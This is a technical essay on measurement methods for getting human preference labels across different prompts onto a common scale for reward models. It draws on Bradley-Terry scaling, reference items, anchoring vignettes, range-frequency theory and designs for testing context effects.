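At least for video, links (comparisons between different scenes) are most useful when they make up a small share of all comparisons. In *Analysing the Impact of Cross-Content Pairs on Pairwise Comparison Scaling*, Zerman, Valenzise and Smolic (2019) repeatedly drew random subsets of real comparisons and checked how well the resulting scores matched the ratings. On average, the match was best when links made up 15.4% of the comparisons in a five-scene dataset and 21.5% in a two-scene dataset. Same-scene comparisons mattered more than links. In the five-scene dataset, it took about 100 extra links to make up for losing 13 same-scene comparisons.

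These percentages would mislead a developer who applied them to prompts. The simulation always kept the comparisons with the uncompressed originals, which already joined the scenes at zero. Even without those comparisons, five scenes need only four links. Joining $K$ separate prompts takes at least $K-1$ links, because each link can merge at most two pieces into one, so 5,000 prompts need at least 4,999.

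Suppose each of the 5,000 prompts has two answers and one same-prompt comparison, as in most preference data. If links make up 15% of all comparisons, there are about 882 of them, and the prompts still form at least 4,118 separate pieces. With $m$ same-prompt comparisons per prompt, the smallest share of links that can connect everything is

$$\frac{K-1}{mK + K - 1} \approx \frac{1}{m+1}$$

This is 50% for $m = 1$. It falls to 15% only when each prompt has nearly six same-prompt comparisons, which requires more than two answers per prompt or several labellers for the same pair. The minimum also assumes that the developer plans every link. If the links join prompts at random, many connect prompts that already have a path between them, so the whole set is likely to be connected only after about $\tfrac{K}{2}\ln K$ links, or 21,000.

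A connected set can still have very inaccurate levels. In the Bradley-Terry model, $n$ choices between two closely matched answers determine the difference between their scores with a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. Sixteen choices per link give an error of 0.5 and require 80,000 labels in total. If the links form a chain, two prompts are on average 1,667 links apart, and the error in their relative level grows to about 20, which makes the scale useless. If every prompt is instead linked to one central answer, any two prompts are two links apart and the error is 0.7.

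However, the central answer would have to be close in quality to all the others. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) point out in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that when everyone makes the same choice, the data can't show how large the gap in quality is. A developer would therefore need several central answers at different levels of quality, and would have to link them very precisely.

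Grouping prompts by topic reduces the number of links needed. With 50 topics, 49 links are enough, and 100 choices per link would take 4,900 labels. But this puts individual prompts on one scale only if all the prompts in a topic have the same level. A request for pancakes and a request for a wedding cake are both about baking, but a developer who gives them the same offset ignores that the second is much harder to answer well.

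A reward model can make weaker assumptions, because a link between the pancake request and the question about blood pressure tablets also affects its scores for waffles and other medicines. The number of links it needs depends on how many features determine the level of a prompt, and could be far below 4,999. The model could also extend a link to prompts that differ in an important way, and the labels would not reveal the mistake.

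More links reduce random error but not a shared bias. Suppose context adds $c_A$, $c_B$ and $c_C$ to labellers' impressions of answers on three topics. A developer might check the links by going round the loop from $A$ to $B$ to $C$ and back, since the score differences should sum to zero. The biases in those differences are

$$(c_A - c_B) + (c_B - c_C) + (c_C - c_A) = 0$$

so they pass the check perfectly. Direct choices between unlike items do shift with context in experiments on loudness, so this is a realistic way for a linked scale to be precise and wrong.

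Ratings can replace some of the links between separate sets of comparisons. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues combine ratings and choices by assuming that a score $q$ on the choice scale is a linear function of the rating, $q = a\pi + b$, with the same $a$ and $b$ for all items. In their simulation, they split the comparisons into two unconnected sets and removed a fifth of the ratings. The combined method still had an average error of 0.207, almost as low as the 0.200 from connected comparisons that took the same time to collect. Ratings alone, given the same time, had an error of 0.277. In a real dataset of ages judged from photographs, the comparisons formed unconnected sets and could not be scaled on their own, but adding them to the ratings raised the correlation with true age from 0.89 to 0.91.

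The assumption of one $a$ and one $b$ fails if raters use different standards for different topics. The simulation could not show this because all of its items came from one photograph and its ratings were true quality plus random noise. If raters scored medical answers one point too low, the combined scale would include that error in the difference between topics. Ratings can therefore replace links with less work only if they already have the comparability that the links were meant to provide.

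### Reference items

A developer can also put *reference items*, whose quality is already known, into every labelling session. The International Telecommunication Union's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes the best-known example, a listening test called MUSHRA. A listener switches freely between up to twelve versions of one piece of music and rates each from 0 to 100. One version is an unmarked copy of the original. Two others are copies with the high frequencies filtered out, above 7 kilohertz in one and above 3.5 kilohertz in the other.

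The reference items help identify unreliable listeners. The ITU excludes anyone who rates the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the pieces, or the 7-kilohertz copy above 90 on more than 15% of them. The same check could work for labelling if each batch included a flawless answer and a visibly faulty one.

Reference items could also correct the scale. If a session turns hidden quality $s$ into a rating $J_k(s) = a_k + b_k s$, and every session includes a poor answer $L$ and a good answer $H$, then

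$$\frac{J_k(s) - J_k(L)}{J_k(H) - J_k(L)} = \frac{s - s_L}{s_H - s_L}$$

The constants $a_k$ and $b_k$ cancel, so the position of a new answer between the two reference items is the same in every session. The correction depends on the rating rule being linear. Range-frequency theory predicts a curve that bends where items are crowded, and a two-point correction can only partly undo that bend.

Both sets of answers in the worked example for that theory contain answers of quality 3, 6 and 9. Suppose the answers of quality 3 and 9 are the reference items, rated 2.5 and 5 in the first set and 1 and 5 in the second. Rescaling the second set's ratings so that the reference items match raises the rating of the answer of quality 6 from 2.5 to 3.44, compared with 3.75 in the first set. The correction removes three quarters of the discrepancy, but the remainder would still change the order of closely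 matched answers from different sessions.

A listening experiment shows how large the discrepancy can be in practice. Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, had 120 people rate eleven filtered versions of one recording. There were two sets of versions. Both contained the hidden original and the two standard filtered copies, but the remaining versions were mostly good in one set and mostly poor in the other. The 7-kilohertz copy, which is supposed to mark the middle of the scale, was rated 27.3 points lower on the 100-point scale in the mostly good set than in the mostly poor one.

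Range-frequency theory predicts nearly this result. The 7-kilohertz copy was third from the bottom of the first set and eighth from the bottom of the second, so its frequency value rose from 0.2 to 0.7. The best and worst items were the same in both sets, so its range value did not change. If the two values have equal weight, the rating should rise by half of 0.5, or 25 points. The two ends of the scale hardly moved, so a correction based on them would have removed almost none of the shift.

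Zieliński hoped to reduce the bias by showing listeners one slider at a time instead of a row, but this made no useful difference. Earlier experiments with experienced listeners found maximum shifts of 22% and 17% of the scale, so experience may help somewhat. The analysis excluded 16 of the 60 people who heard the mostly good set and 5 of the 60 who heard the mostly poor one because they failed reliability checks. This imbalance may have affected the size of the shift, but it is unlikely to explain why there was one.

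More reference items would allow a curved correction that gives the 7-kilohertz copy the same value in both sets. However, the ITU advises against using additional reference items to rescale results between tests. A reference item's rating depends on the items around it, and a reference item from recipes can be used only to measure how the rater's scale for recipes has moved.

To put recipes and medical answers on one scale, the developer needs reference answers of both kinds that are known to be equally good. In a listening test, the same filter is supposed to degrade any music by a similar amount, and the ITU says a good reference item should depend only to a limited extent on content. Text has no obvious equivalent. Deleting the second half of a pancake recipe makes it useless, but deleting the second half of a medical answer might remove only repetition, or it might remove an essential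 warning. If experts instead choose reference answers that seem equally good, they are making the same cross-prompt judgment that the reference answers were supposed to replace.

Ratings collected in separate sessions can be put on one scale afterwards, but the process is slow. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe LIVE, an image dataset whose creators collected ratings in seven sessions, each with a different type of distortion. To align the sessions, the creators had to run eight more experiments in which people rated some of the images again. A developer who has each topic rated in a separate session would need to do similar work to get a single scale.

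### Reference answers that reveal a rater's standard

Survey researchers use reference items to compare people rather than sessions. A survey might ask people in two countries to rate their own health and that of several briefly described imaginary people. If respondents in one country rate health more generously, they will tend to rate the imaginary people higher too. This method is called *anchoring vignettes*, and the descriptions are the reference items.

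In the simplest version, the researcher keeps only where a person's own rating falls among their ratings of the descriptions, and discards the size of the gaps. For model answers, suppose a doctor rates a weak reference answer 1, a strong one 3, and a new medical answer 2, while a layperson rates them 3, 5 and 4. Their ratings of the new answer differ by two points, but both put it between the reference answers, so the corrected labels agree. Two reference answers allow five positions: below both, equal to the weaker, between them, equal to the stronger, and above both.

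The method makes two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that a person judges the descriptions by the same standard as their own health. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives a given description as the same level of health, apart from random error. Researchers can test the first by checking whether corrected answers match an objective measurement better than uncorrected answers do. They can test the second only partly, by checking whether people rank the descriptions in the same order, because people can agree on the order and still disagree about the levels.

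Response consistency is easier to achieve in labelling than in a health survey, because the reference answers can look like all the others and raters don't need to know which they are. Equivalence is less certain, because raters may differ in what they know. A doctor may see that the weaker reference answer omits a dangerous drug interaction, while a layperson thinks both reference answers are good and gives each a 5. The layperson's rating of a third answer then can't be placed between the two, and rescaling can't correct for the difference in knowledge.

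Even when both assumptions hold for every rater, they make raters comparable only within a topic. A medical answer halfway between two medical reference answers is as good as a recipe halfway between two reference recipes only if the two pairs of references match in quality. To compare answers across topics, a developer would need a stronger version of equivalence that holds across prompts as well as across people. The method is therefore most useful when different people rate different topics, because it removes differences in strictness before the developer collects links between the topics.

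### A standard from outside the topic

Taste researchers have another reason to distrust reference items. They can't rely on a drink tasting equally sweet to two people, because some people, known as supertasters, are born with more taste buds and perceive stronger tastes. *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* (Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues, 2004) compares verbal labels to marks on an elastic ruler. "Very strong" describes a weaker sensation when applied to the smell of a rose than to a headache, and a weaker taste when used by someone to whom all tastes are faint.

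*Magnitude matching* uses a standard from outside the domain being rated. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude* describes an experiment in which supertasters and other people rated a cola about equally sweet, slightly above the middle of the scale. They then adjusted a tone until it was as loud as the cola was sweet. The supertasters set it to 90 decibels and the others to 80. The supertasters' tone was about twice as loud, so the cola was about twice as sweet to them, a difference that did not show in the ratings.

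This conclusion requires that the two groups hear equally well, or at least that differences in hearing are unrelated to differences in taste. The standard also can't be too closely related to taste. Supertasters feel more burn from chili and more creaminess from ice cream, so using either sensation as the standard would hide part of the difference in sweetness.

The top label of the *general labelled magnitude scale* is "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind", so people have to judge a taste against all other sensations, including pain and noise. Bartoshuk and colleagues had 100 people rate tastes and tones on this scale and by magnitude matching, and the results were similar. This is good evidence that the simpler scale can replace the matching task, but weaker evidence that both are correct, because both would fail if people with a strong sense of taste also had stronger sensations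 in general.

The version for liking has the same weakness. According to *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale*, a study with 200 panellists for each scale, this version can validly compare how much groups like a food, provided their most extreme pleasures have nothing to do with food. The top of the scale means something different to someone whose greatest pleasure is eating than to someone whose greatest pleasure was the birth of a child.

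The labels on these scales are not evenly spaced. *One of the major challenges of masking the bitter taste in medications* gives their positions as 6 for "weak", 17 for "medium", 34.7 for "strong" and 52.5 for "very strong", out of 100. Researchers chose these positions so that the results would resemble people's direct estimates of magnitude. The same review reports that ratings of a single quinine solution ranged from 8.7 to 90. That spread may reflect both real differences in how bitter the solution tasted and differences in how people used the scale, and the two can't be separated from the ratings alone.

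For model answers, the outside standard could be a small set of everyday texts, such as instructions for changing a tyre, that both doctors and other labellers rate. If the doctors rate those texts a point lower than the others do, the developer could add a point to their medical ratings. If they rate those texts the same as the others but rate medical answers more strictly, the correction doesn't change their medical ratings. That may be right, since doctors can notice faults that others miss, or it may preserve a professional habit of rating harshly.

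A general label would go further, because it could also affect how one person compares topics. The top of the scale could read "serves its request as fully as any answer to any request could". This discourages a labeller from using the whole scale separately for each topic. The labeller would still have to imagine how good an answer to each request could be, and a layperson may have little idea how much a satisfactory medical answer leaves out. Answers the labeller has recently read may still affect the judgment, and research on taste does not show where on the scale such labels should go.

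Labellers should also not know which item is the standard. When people match the intensity of stimuli across two senses, their matches depend on which stimulus they adjust. *Cross-modal matching and internal references* argues that this bias should disappear if people instead choose the more intense of two stimuli without knowing which is the standard. A developer who compares every new answer with a central reference answer could similarly hide the reference by varying the central answers and giving them no special position on the screen.

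### Asking about ratios, gaps and extremes

A developer can also change the question instead of adding items. In *magnitude estimation*, people give numbers in proportion to what they perceive. In Hanover College's example, a standard stimulus has the value 20, so one that seems twice as intense gets a 40. A labeller could similarly give a 40 to an answer twice as helpful as the standard one. The scale has no maximum, so an outstanding answer can get a much higher number than any before it.

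It is doubtful whether these numbers are ratios. Birnbaum (1980) tested two theories on nine experiments in which people judged "ratios" or "differences" between stimuli. The results strongly favoured the theory that people subtract in both cases and then turn the difference into a number in different ways. In that theory, the estimated ratio of two answers is approximately

$$\frac{M_a}{M_b} \approx e^{k(s_a - s_b)}$$

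"Twice as good" then means a fixed gap in quality of $\ln 2 / k$. A developer could recover gaps by taking logarithms, but could not determine a zero point for quality from the numbers.

Skipping that step changes which gaps look large. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) describe the relation between ratings and magnitude estimates as a curve that flattens towards the top, often close to a logarithm. If three answers have estimates of 10, 20 and 40, the second gap is twice as large as the first, but on a logarithmic rating scale the gaps are equal. A reward model trained on ratings would therefore learn different gaps from one trained on magnitude estimates. Levels depend on the standard answer used for comparison. If recipes have one standard answer and medical answers another, and both have the value 20, the numbers don't show which standard is better.

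Another design asks about gaps directly. Junge and Reisenzein (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling versus Ordinal Difference Scaling of emotion intensity*, compare two versions. In one, people see two pairs and decide which pair differs more. In the other, they see one pair and grade the size of the difference. The first would suit the recipes and medical answers. A labeller would read both recipes and both medical answers, and decide whether the better recipe is further ahead of the worse one than the better medical answer is of the other. With $a$ and $b$ as the recipes and $d$ and $e$ as the medical answers, the choice depends on

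$$\big[r(x_1,a) - r(x_1,b)\big] - \big[r(x_2,d) - r(x_2,e)\big]$$

When labellers compare the gap in quality between two answers to one prompt with the gap between two answers to another, each prompt's offset cancels because it applies equally to both of that prompt's answers. These judgments therefore measure gaps from different prompts in a common unit, which same-prompt choices do only if labellers are equally noisy on every prompt. They don't show whether the answers to one prompt are better overall than the answers to another. They also depend on whether labellers can judge a gap between medical answers without comparing it with the usual gap between medical answers. If they can't, every topic will seem to have the same spread in quality.

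*Best-worst scaling* gets more comparisons from each answer read. A labeller sees four answers and picks the best and the worst, which settles five of the six possible pairs, all but the order of the middle two. If the four answers belong to four prompts, each set can merge four pieces of the graph into one, so connecting 5,000 prompts takes at least 1,667 sets instead of 4,999 pairs. The labeller then reads 6,668 answers instead of 9,998, about a third fewer.

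The five comparisons are not independent, because if the labeller misreads the answer chosen as best, all three of its comparisons are wrong. Four unlike prompts are also hard to keep in mind at once, and the best and worst answers are harder to pick when all four are adequate than when one is excellent and one is terrible. The design reduces the labelling work needed to link prompts, but each pick is still a judgment across prompts and can be affected by context in the same way as an ordinary linking comparison.

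### What each design can secure

The table lists what each design contributes if its assumptions hold. "Levels" refers to levels across prompts, and the numbers are for 5,000 prompts.

| Design | Order within a prompt | Differences | Levels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt choices | Yes | Only with equal noise on every prompt | No | One comparison per pair |
| Linking comparisons | Only indirectly | Improved by links at several quality levels | Yes, if topic context does not shift the choices | At least 4,999 links, or assumptions about similar prompts |
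| The same reference items in every session | Yes, with ratings | Yes, if the rating scale is a straight line | Across sessions, but not across topics | Extra ratings in each session |
| Equally good reference answers for every prompt | Yes, with ratings | Yes, if the gaps between them also match | Yes | Two matched answers per prompt, or 10,000 in all |
| Vignettes | Yes, but coarsely | No, in the simplest version | Across raters within a topic | Several extra ratings per rater and topic |
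| Outside standard or general labels | Yes | Depends on the spacing of the labels | Across groups of raters; across topics only if the labels mean the same for each | A few extra ratings, or new wording |
| Magnitude estimation | Yes | After taking logarithms, if people judge differences | Only with one standard for all prompts | Training raters to use an open-ended scale |
| Comparing two gaps | Yes, if labellers also say which answer is better | Yes, if topic context does not shift the gaps | No | Two prompts and four answers per judgment |
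| Best-worst choices from four prompts | Only indirectly | Only with equal noise | Yes, on the same condition as links | At least 1,667 sets of four answers |

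## Controlling the labelling session and testing for comparability

Linking comparisons and reference items both give wrong levels if labellers judge recipes by one standard and medical answers by another. A developer can try to prevent this by controlling what labellers see, and can test for it by deliberately varying what they see and checking whether the labels change.

### Order and the mix of prompts

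Randomising the order of answers keeps the context set the same but varies which answer comes just before each one. In the earlier contrast model, an answer of quality $s$ makes an impression of $s + 0.2\,(s - s_{\text{prev}})$. Suppose half the answers in the session are medical, with an average quality of 7, and half are recipes, with an average of 5. If each topic has its own block, a medical answer of quality 6 makes an average impression of 5.8 and a recipe of quality 6 makes one of 6.2. If the developer shuffles the topics together, the previous answer has an average quality of 6 for both topics, so both answers make an average impression of 6. Individual labels still vary with the previous answer, but this noise favours neither topic.

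Shuffling doesn't help if labellers compare each medical answer with the other medical answers they remember. The medical answers are better than the recipes whatever the order, so labellers always hold a new medical answer to a higher standard. More labels would reduce the noise but not this bias.

Mixing topics may not lead labellers to use one standard for everything. In every comparison Mellers and Birnbaum asked for, students saw a circle beside a dot pattern, yet they still seemed to judge dot patterns against other dot patterns. Mixing may work better for recipes and medical answers, which have more in common than circles and dot patterns do.

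Blocking has a clearer drawback, because the developer has to align the blocks afterwards, as the creators of the LIVE image dataset did. But Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out that separate sessions made the raters' task simpler. A developer who mixes topics may therefore get somewhat noisier labels, but has a better chance of getting them on a common scale.

Labellers' context sets will also be more alike if everyone sees the same distribution of answers. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against giving each observer a different set of comparisons, at least when the analysis doesn't allow for differences between observers. Nobody can label 5,000 prompts in a session, but a developer could sort the answers by topic and rough quality, then include the same proportion of each group in every batch. This makes labellers comparable with one another, but not topics.

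### Practice items, finer scales and even spacing

Practice items that include very good and very bad answers set the ends of the range before the real labelling begins. Mellers and Birnbaum gave their students 24 to 33 representative practice trials before the comparison tasks. They suspect that people without practice, or without instructions about the extremes, put several items in the same category and use only a few points of the scale.

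However, knowing the range does not remove the effect of rank. In their rating experiment, students saw all 11 dot patterns together on one sheet and rated the whole set twice. The analysis used only the second round, and the ratings still depended on whether the other patterns were mostly light or mostly dark.

Reading all the items first also doesn't displace the standards that people bring with them. In the first salary experiment, everyone read the full list before rating anything, yet 34 people gave every salary the lowest rating and 14 gave every salary the highest. The main analysis left these people out, and average ratings still ranged only from 1.6 to 5.6 on the seven-point scale. Birnbaum and Rouvere suggest that participants were saving the extreme ratings for salaries outside the list.

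Sample ratings in the guidelines are part of the context too. Mellers and Birnbaum had some students judge how dark each pattern was compared with a standard worth 100. The examples in the instructions went up to 300 for some of them and 900 for others. Those who saw the larger examples gave much higher numbers to the same patterns, although the instructions allowed any number. If the guidelines for medical answers contain more generous sample ratings than those for recipes, the ratings will probably differ for that reason alone.

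Adding response categories reduces context effects least when there are many distinct items, and in preference data nearly every answer is a distinct item. Even with only 11 patterns, Mellers and Birnbaum found quite a large context effect on a 100-point scale.

The developer could instead choose answers whose qualities are evenly spaced. Range value and rank are then equal, so range-frequency theory predicts that ratings rise linearly with quality. But the developer would need to know the qualities beforehand. Mellers and Birnbaum similarly object to Poulton's advice to space physical stimuli logarithmically, because the advice assumes a law of sensation that the experiment ought to test.

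Spacing answers evenly in quality also preserves only the differences within a topic. If each topic has its own context set, recipes evenly spaced from quality 1 to 5 get the same ratings as medical answers evenly spaced from 5 to 9. Spacing answers out in time doesn't guarantee comparable ratings either, because the anchors in Bahník's experiment still had an effect after twelve other questions.

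### Varying the context on purpose

If a developer standardises the labelling session, the labels may hold only for that session. Birnbaum's alternative, *systextual design*, varies the context systematically and uses a theory of context to estimate values that stay the same across contexts.

Birnbaum and Rouvere describe an early application of range-frequency theory from 1974, in which people judged the size of numbers in nine distributions. Birnbaum used the theory to estimate one set of subjective values from all nine. These values were linearly related to values from a separate study, in which people judged "ratios" and "differences" between pairs of numbers. Agreement between two tasks is stronger evidence than a good fit to the ratings alone, because a flexible model can fit ratings even when its assumptions are wrong.

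For preference labels, the developer would place the same answers among different neighbours in several sessions and fit the theory to all the ratings at once. With estimates of the weight $w$ and the context sets, the formula can run backwards from a judgment $J$ to hidden quality:

$$R = \frac{J - (1-w)F}{w}, \qquad s = s_{\min} + R\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})$$

In the worked example for range-frequency theory, an answer of quality 6 was rated 3.75 in one set and 2.5 in the other. The first rating corresponds to a $J$ of 0.6875. With a frequency value of 0.75, this gives a range value of 0.625 and a quality of $1 + 0.625 \times 8 = 6$. The second rating corresponds to a $J$ of 0.375. With a frequency value of 0.25, this gives a range value of 0.5 and a quality of $3 + 0.5 \times 6 = 6$. If the developer had wrongly set $w$ to 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimates would have been 6.2 and 5.75, so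 a moderate error in the weight changes the estimates only slightly here.

To do this calculation, the developer must know where both ranges lie on one quality scale. Items shared between sessions can establish this, but recipes and medical answers have no items in common. If the medical answers run from 3 to 9 and the developer assumes 1 to 7, every corrected medical score is two points too low, and the developer can't detect the error from the ratings. Fitting the theory can therefore remove differences between sessions, but the developer needs other information to place different topics on the same scale.

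Sometimes a simpler correction is enough. In their second salary experiment, Birnbaum and Rouvere kept 13 salaries at the same ranks in four lists but varied the lowest salary (\$26,000 or \$40,000) and the highest (\$52,000 or \$70,000). Range-frequency theory implies that the average ratings from any two of these lists should fall on a straight line when plotted against each other, and among the 500 people in the main analysis they nearly did. A developer who keeps the ranks constant could therefore align two sessions with a pair of reference items. A clear curve would suggest that something other than the lowest and highest items had changed.

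The answers that labellers remember from elsewhere are harder to allow for. Birnbaum and Rouvere modelled the effective context as an average of the salary distribution on the list and the one people brought with them. The fit was fairly good, but they consider two lists too few for strong conclusions. They also suggest asking people, before and after they see a list, which salaries they would rate 1, 2, 3 and so on. Labellers could pick an example of each rating from a stock of old answers at the start and end of a session, and a change in their picks would suggest that their standard had moved.

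### The same answers in two batches

The most direct test puts the same answers in two batches and varies some of the items around them. Suppose the developer wants to know whether context affects comparisons between recipes and medical answers. Both batches contain the same *targets*, which are two pancake recipes and two answers about blood pressure tablets, and the same other recipes. Only the remaining medical items, the *fillers*, differ. In one batch they are easy questions with mostly good answers, and in the other they are hard questions with mostly poor answers.

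It is important to change the fillers for only one topic. If the recipe and medical fillers both became easier, labellers' impressions of all the targets might fall by the same amount, and the shift would cancel out when they chose between a recipe and a medical answer. Mellers and Birnbaum likewise changed only the dot patterns and kept the circles the same.

The developer assigns labellers to the batches at random. Within each batch, some labellers rate single answers and others choose between answers, so that nobody can adjust a choice to fit an earlier rating. The cross-prompt targets should be a recipe and a medical answer that labellers choose about equally often in a pilot, because a shift in impressions changes the choice percentages most when they are near 50%.

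How many judgments are necessary depends on the smallest change worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a move from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each batch needs about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a move from 50% to 60% takes about 390 judgments per batch, and detecting a move from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560. The first move is a shift of 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the medical fillers are on average 2 points better in one batch than in the other, a context effect $\lambda$ of 0.2 would produce this shift. That value of $\lambda$ is near the bottom of the range in the loudness experiments.

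These numbers assume independent judgments, but the same person's choices tend to go the same way, so ten choices by one labeller contain less information than ten choices by ten labellers. If each labeller makes ten choices and those choices have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs about 740 judgments per batch instead of 390. The developer also has to exclude labellers carefully. The salary experiment lost many more participants from one list than from the other, and a similar imbalance from removing "unreliable" labellers could create or hide a difference between batches.

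Ratings need far fewer judgments than choices do. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, 63 per batch are enough to detect a half-point shift. A small study could therefore find a clear effect on ratings and none on choices because it had too few choices. Birnbaum and Rouvere make this criticism of an earlier salary study, which reported the lack of a significant rank effect as evidence against rank, although the study was not designed to detect one.

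A shift between the batches could have two causes. Labellers in the hard batch might become more forgiving because they have read worse answers, or because they have learned how hard medical questions can be. Repeating the test with the same filler questions in both batches, but good answers in one and poor answers in the other, would separate the two causes.

Another batch can distinguish between the theories. The table shows the ratings they predict, on a five-point scale, for a medical target of quality 6. The predictions for range-frequency theory weight range and rank equally, and those for decision by sampling use its simplest version, which depends only on rank.

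| Qualities of the medical answers | Range-frequency theory | Decision by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, **6**, 9 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 1, **6**, 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5, 9 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, **6**, 15 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

Both theories predict a large drop when most of the fillers improve. Only range-frequency theory predicts a drop when the best filler improves and the target keeps its rank.

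### Checking that choices add up

If all choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on a single scale, different comparisons have to fit together. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be answers to one prompt and $b$ an answer to another, and write $L(a,b)$ for the log-odds that $a$ beats $b$, the logarithm of its wins divided by its losses. Then

$$L(a_1,b) - L(a_2,b) = L(a_1,a_2)$$

because the score of $b$ cancels. The table shows one set of results that passes this check and one that fails.

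| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ beats $b$ | 80% | 80% |
| $a_2$ beats $b$ | 60% | 60% |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| $a_1$ beats $a_2$ directly | 73% | 90% |
| Log-odds of the direct choice | 0.99 | 2.20 |

In the failing case, the gap between the two recipes is less than half as large when labellers compare each with a medical answer as when they compare the two directly. This might be because cross-prompt choices are noisier, or because labellers use different criteria in the two tasks. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note that people can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality of the items decides each comparison.

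A third possible cause is disagreement between labellers. Suppose everyone sees a gap of 1 between the recipes, with the medical answer midway between them. Half the labellers then add 2 to every recipe's score, and the other half subtract 2. Each half passes the check on its own, but when the developer pools their choices, the better recipe beats the medical answer 55% of the time and the worse one 45%, which implies a gap of only 0.43. The developer should therefore fit a separate topic preference for each labeller before concluding that the answers have no common scale.

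Mellers and Birnbaum ran a similar check on ratios of darkness. If one pattern is four times as dark as a second, and the second is twice as dark as a third, the first should be eight times as dark as the third. When different students judged patterns against different standards, their other judgments implied that a pattern of 90 dots was 15.9 times as dark as one of 12 dots, but the average direct answer was 7.5. When the same students judged patterns against many standards, the ratios were reasonably consistent. Having the same labellers make all three comparisons would similarly avoid one source of false alarms.

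The check is also unreliable for ratings. In a 1983 experiment, Mellers and Birnbaum made two exam scores appear to interact, and then reversed the interaction, by changing which combinations of scores people saw. So when ratings fail to add up, the cause may be the mix of items in the session.

The number of choices collected limits how precise the test can be. With 100 choices for each of the three pairs in the passing case, the discrepancy has a standard error of about 0.39, and with 390 choices per pair it falls to 0.20. As with linking comparisons, nearly unanimous results are of little use, so the medical answer should be close in quality to both recipes.

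Scores can pass the additivity check even if their levels are wrong. If context adds 0.5 to every recipe's score in cross-prompt choices, the 80% and 60% become 87% and 71%, but the difference in log-odds is still 0.98. The bias cancels for the same reason that the score of $b$ does. The check can detect incompatible units or criteria, but finding out whether labellers favour a whole topic because of what they have been reading requires a change of context, as in the two-batch test.

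### Repeating items across sessions

Repeating items across sessions shows whether a labeller's standard changes over time. Ghafouri and colleagues propose routine checks that include these repeats, reworded versions of the same item, and random presentation order. They note that widely used preference datasets mostly lack the repeats or time records these checks need. Even a small repeated subset would help, though they don't say how small it could be.

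The average change, with increases and decreases cancelling out, matters more here than the average size of the changes. If half the labellers raise a rating by 20 points and half lower it by 20, the labels are noisy but the scale has not shifted. In PRISM, ratings of similar items differed by an average of 23.7 points, with a standard deviation of 22.2. If repeated ratings in a new study varied that much around a real shift of 10 points on the 100-point scale, the developer would need about 83 repeats from different people to detect it.

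To find out why ratings shift, the developer should show some repeated answers among similar answers and others among better or worse ones. A change in the first group's ratings would suggest drift over time. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that even after careful training, the same person's rating scale can differ substantially from day to day. An additional change in the second group would suggest that the surrounding answers also affect ratings. The developer should choose the repeats at random before anyone rates them, because answers chosen for their unusually high ratings will tend to get lower ones the next time by chance alone.

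Labellers who remember their first rating may repeat it and appear more consistent than they are. Repeat tests also don't detect consistent errors, such as always being too strict with medical answers, or consistent misunderstandings. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every repeat test while measuring something other than what the developer intended.

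### What each result would mean

The table lists the tests. For range-frequency theory and decision by sampling, the assumption is that each topic has its own context set. For anchoring, the assumptions are that early items or numbers change only how labellers use the rating scale, and that sessions open with the same items unless the test changes them.

| Test | No distortion | Range-frequency theory | Decision by sampling | Anchoring |
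|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better medical fillers: ratings of medical targets | Same | Lower | Lower | Same |
| Better medical fillers: choices between a recipe and a medical answer | Same | More often the recipe | More often the recipe | Same |
| Best filler improves, ranks fixed: ratings | Same | Lower | Same, or nearly | Same |
| More fillers between two answers to one prompt: choice between those two | Same | Same, if the choice bypasses the rating scale | Better answer wins more often | Same |
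| Same items, different opening items: later ratings | Same | Same | Same, unless early items are easier to recall | Follow the opening |
| Additivity of choices | Holds | Fails if labellers use relative position only across topics | Roughly holds | Holds |
| Repeats among better answers: average rating | Same | Lower | Lower, as new examples enter memory | Stays near the level set at the start |

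Additivity can hold under decision by sampling because choices in that theory still fit the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of a rank as the score.

Some results would fit more than one explanation. If better medical fillers lowered the ratings of the medical targets but left the cross-prompt choices unchanged, labellers might be using the scale differently without any change in their impressions. They might also be comparing every answer with a single pooled context set. The recipe targets can distinguish between the two, because with a pooled context set, better medical fillers should also lower the ratings of the recipes, even though no recipe in the batch has changed.
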